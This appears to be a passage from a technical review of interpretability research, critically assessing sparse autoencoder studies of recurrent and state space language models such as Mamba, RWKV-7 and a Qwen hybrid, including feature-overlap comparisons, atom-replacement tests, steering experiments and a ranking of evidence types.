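A lens can find only concepts that correspond to words in the vocabulary, and a probe finds only the property it has labels for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has specified in advance. It converts a vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt vector while keeping the list sparse. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one feature, and they work out which by looking at the tokens where the direction's weight isn't zero.

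*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with the transformer Pythia-70m. The researchers recorded which of 10 million Wikipedia tokens activated each feature. They measured the overlap between two features as the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, they found the Pythia feature with the greatest overlap. They report that 99.98% of the Mamba features align strongly with a Pythia feature.

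But "strongly" means an overlap above 0.35, and the highest overlap of any pair was 0.41. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share about 58 tokens. The researchers chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores, and acknowledge that they did not calculate how much overlap to expect by chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would overlap by 0.35. Sparse autoencoder features are usually active on far fewer tokens. Knowing how often these features are active would show whether chance matters here.

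Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba feature that responds to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses and capital letters in Spanish words, whereas its closest match in Pythia responds only to the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces unrelated features together. But this is a single example, and Pythia's autoencoder had almost three times as many features, which would also help it separate unrelated patterns. More importantly, both autoencoders were trained on the residual stream, so the comparison doesn't directly show what the recurrent state contains.

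Young trained sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state itself, mainly in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid whose recurrent layers use the gated delta rule. One token's write to such a state is the product of a key and a value, so Young gave each learned direction, or atom, the same form. An atom then has 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 in the full matrix, and it can take the place of a single write. The test works like this:

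1. Find a token where an atom is active.
2. Remove the model's own write at that token and insert the atom, scaled by its activation.
3. Continue the run and measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones.
4. Repeat with no write at all, and with a random atom.

Replacing the write with the learned atom changed the predictions less than deleting the write did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. In the middle of the three layers tested, the median change was 0.40 with the atom, 1.09 with no write and 2.02 with a random atom, where 0 means identical predictions. In an earlier layer, it was still 2.07 with the atom, compared with 2.82 with no write. These results show that an atom preserves something the model uses from the write, but deletion is a weak baseline because an average write might also do better than nothing. Replacing the write with one from a different token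 would be a useful further control.

The method also worked on a small Mamba-2 model, where the atom beat deletion at 88.1% of positions. On RWKV-7, it did so only 45.3% of the time, no better than chance.

When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting weights, fewer than 1% of the new atoms had a close match in the first set. So it is safer to say that a state can be described by such atoms than to say that any particular atom is one of the model's own features.

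### Ranking the evidence

Prediction, reconstruction and intervention support increasingly strong claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The weakest claim is that the hidden state contains the feature, and the strongest is an explanation of how the network computes its output. Probes support only the weaker claims, while the stronger ones require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

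Reconstruction belongs in between because it accounts for the whole state rather than one named property, but it gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, 10$a$ and 0.1$b$, where $a$ and $b$ are unrelated and vary equally. A reconstruction that keeps only the first explains 99.99% of the variance, but if the output depends only on $b$, it loses all the information that determines the output.

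Something similar may have happened when Young applied the same method to a larger Qwen model with four billion parameters. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was lower than in the small model, though the two errors are not strictly comparable because the states may differ in scale. However, its atoms beat deletion only 48% of the time. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

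Interventions also vary in strength. Adding a large vector can show that the output responds to a direction, but the network might never produce such a state itself. Young steered the small Qwen model toward chosen words by writing their directions into the state for three tokens in a row, at three times the normal size. For words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100%. Across a wider range of words, it rose only from 8.3% to 25.0%, and at six times the normal size it fell back to 16.7%.

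Replacing part of a state with the same part from a different input is more convincing, because it keeps the values closer to those the network produces itself and lets us predict one particular output. The GRUs with 1,024 units passed this test at every position of a sequence, so we can say which of their directions hold which token. No recurrent language model in these studies has passed a test that specific. The closest attempt was the edit meant to turn *Einstein* into *Isaac*. On Mamba-3, editing only the state worked in 16 of 90 trials with the method described above, and in 19 of 90 with an earlier method.
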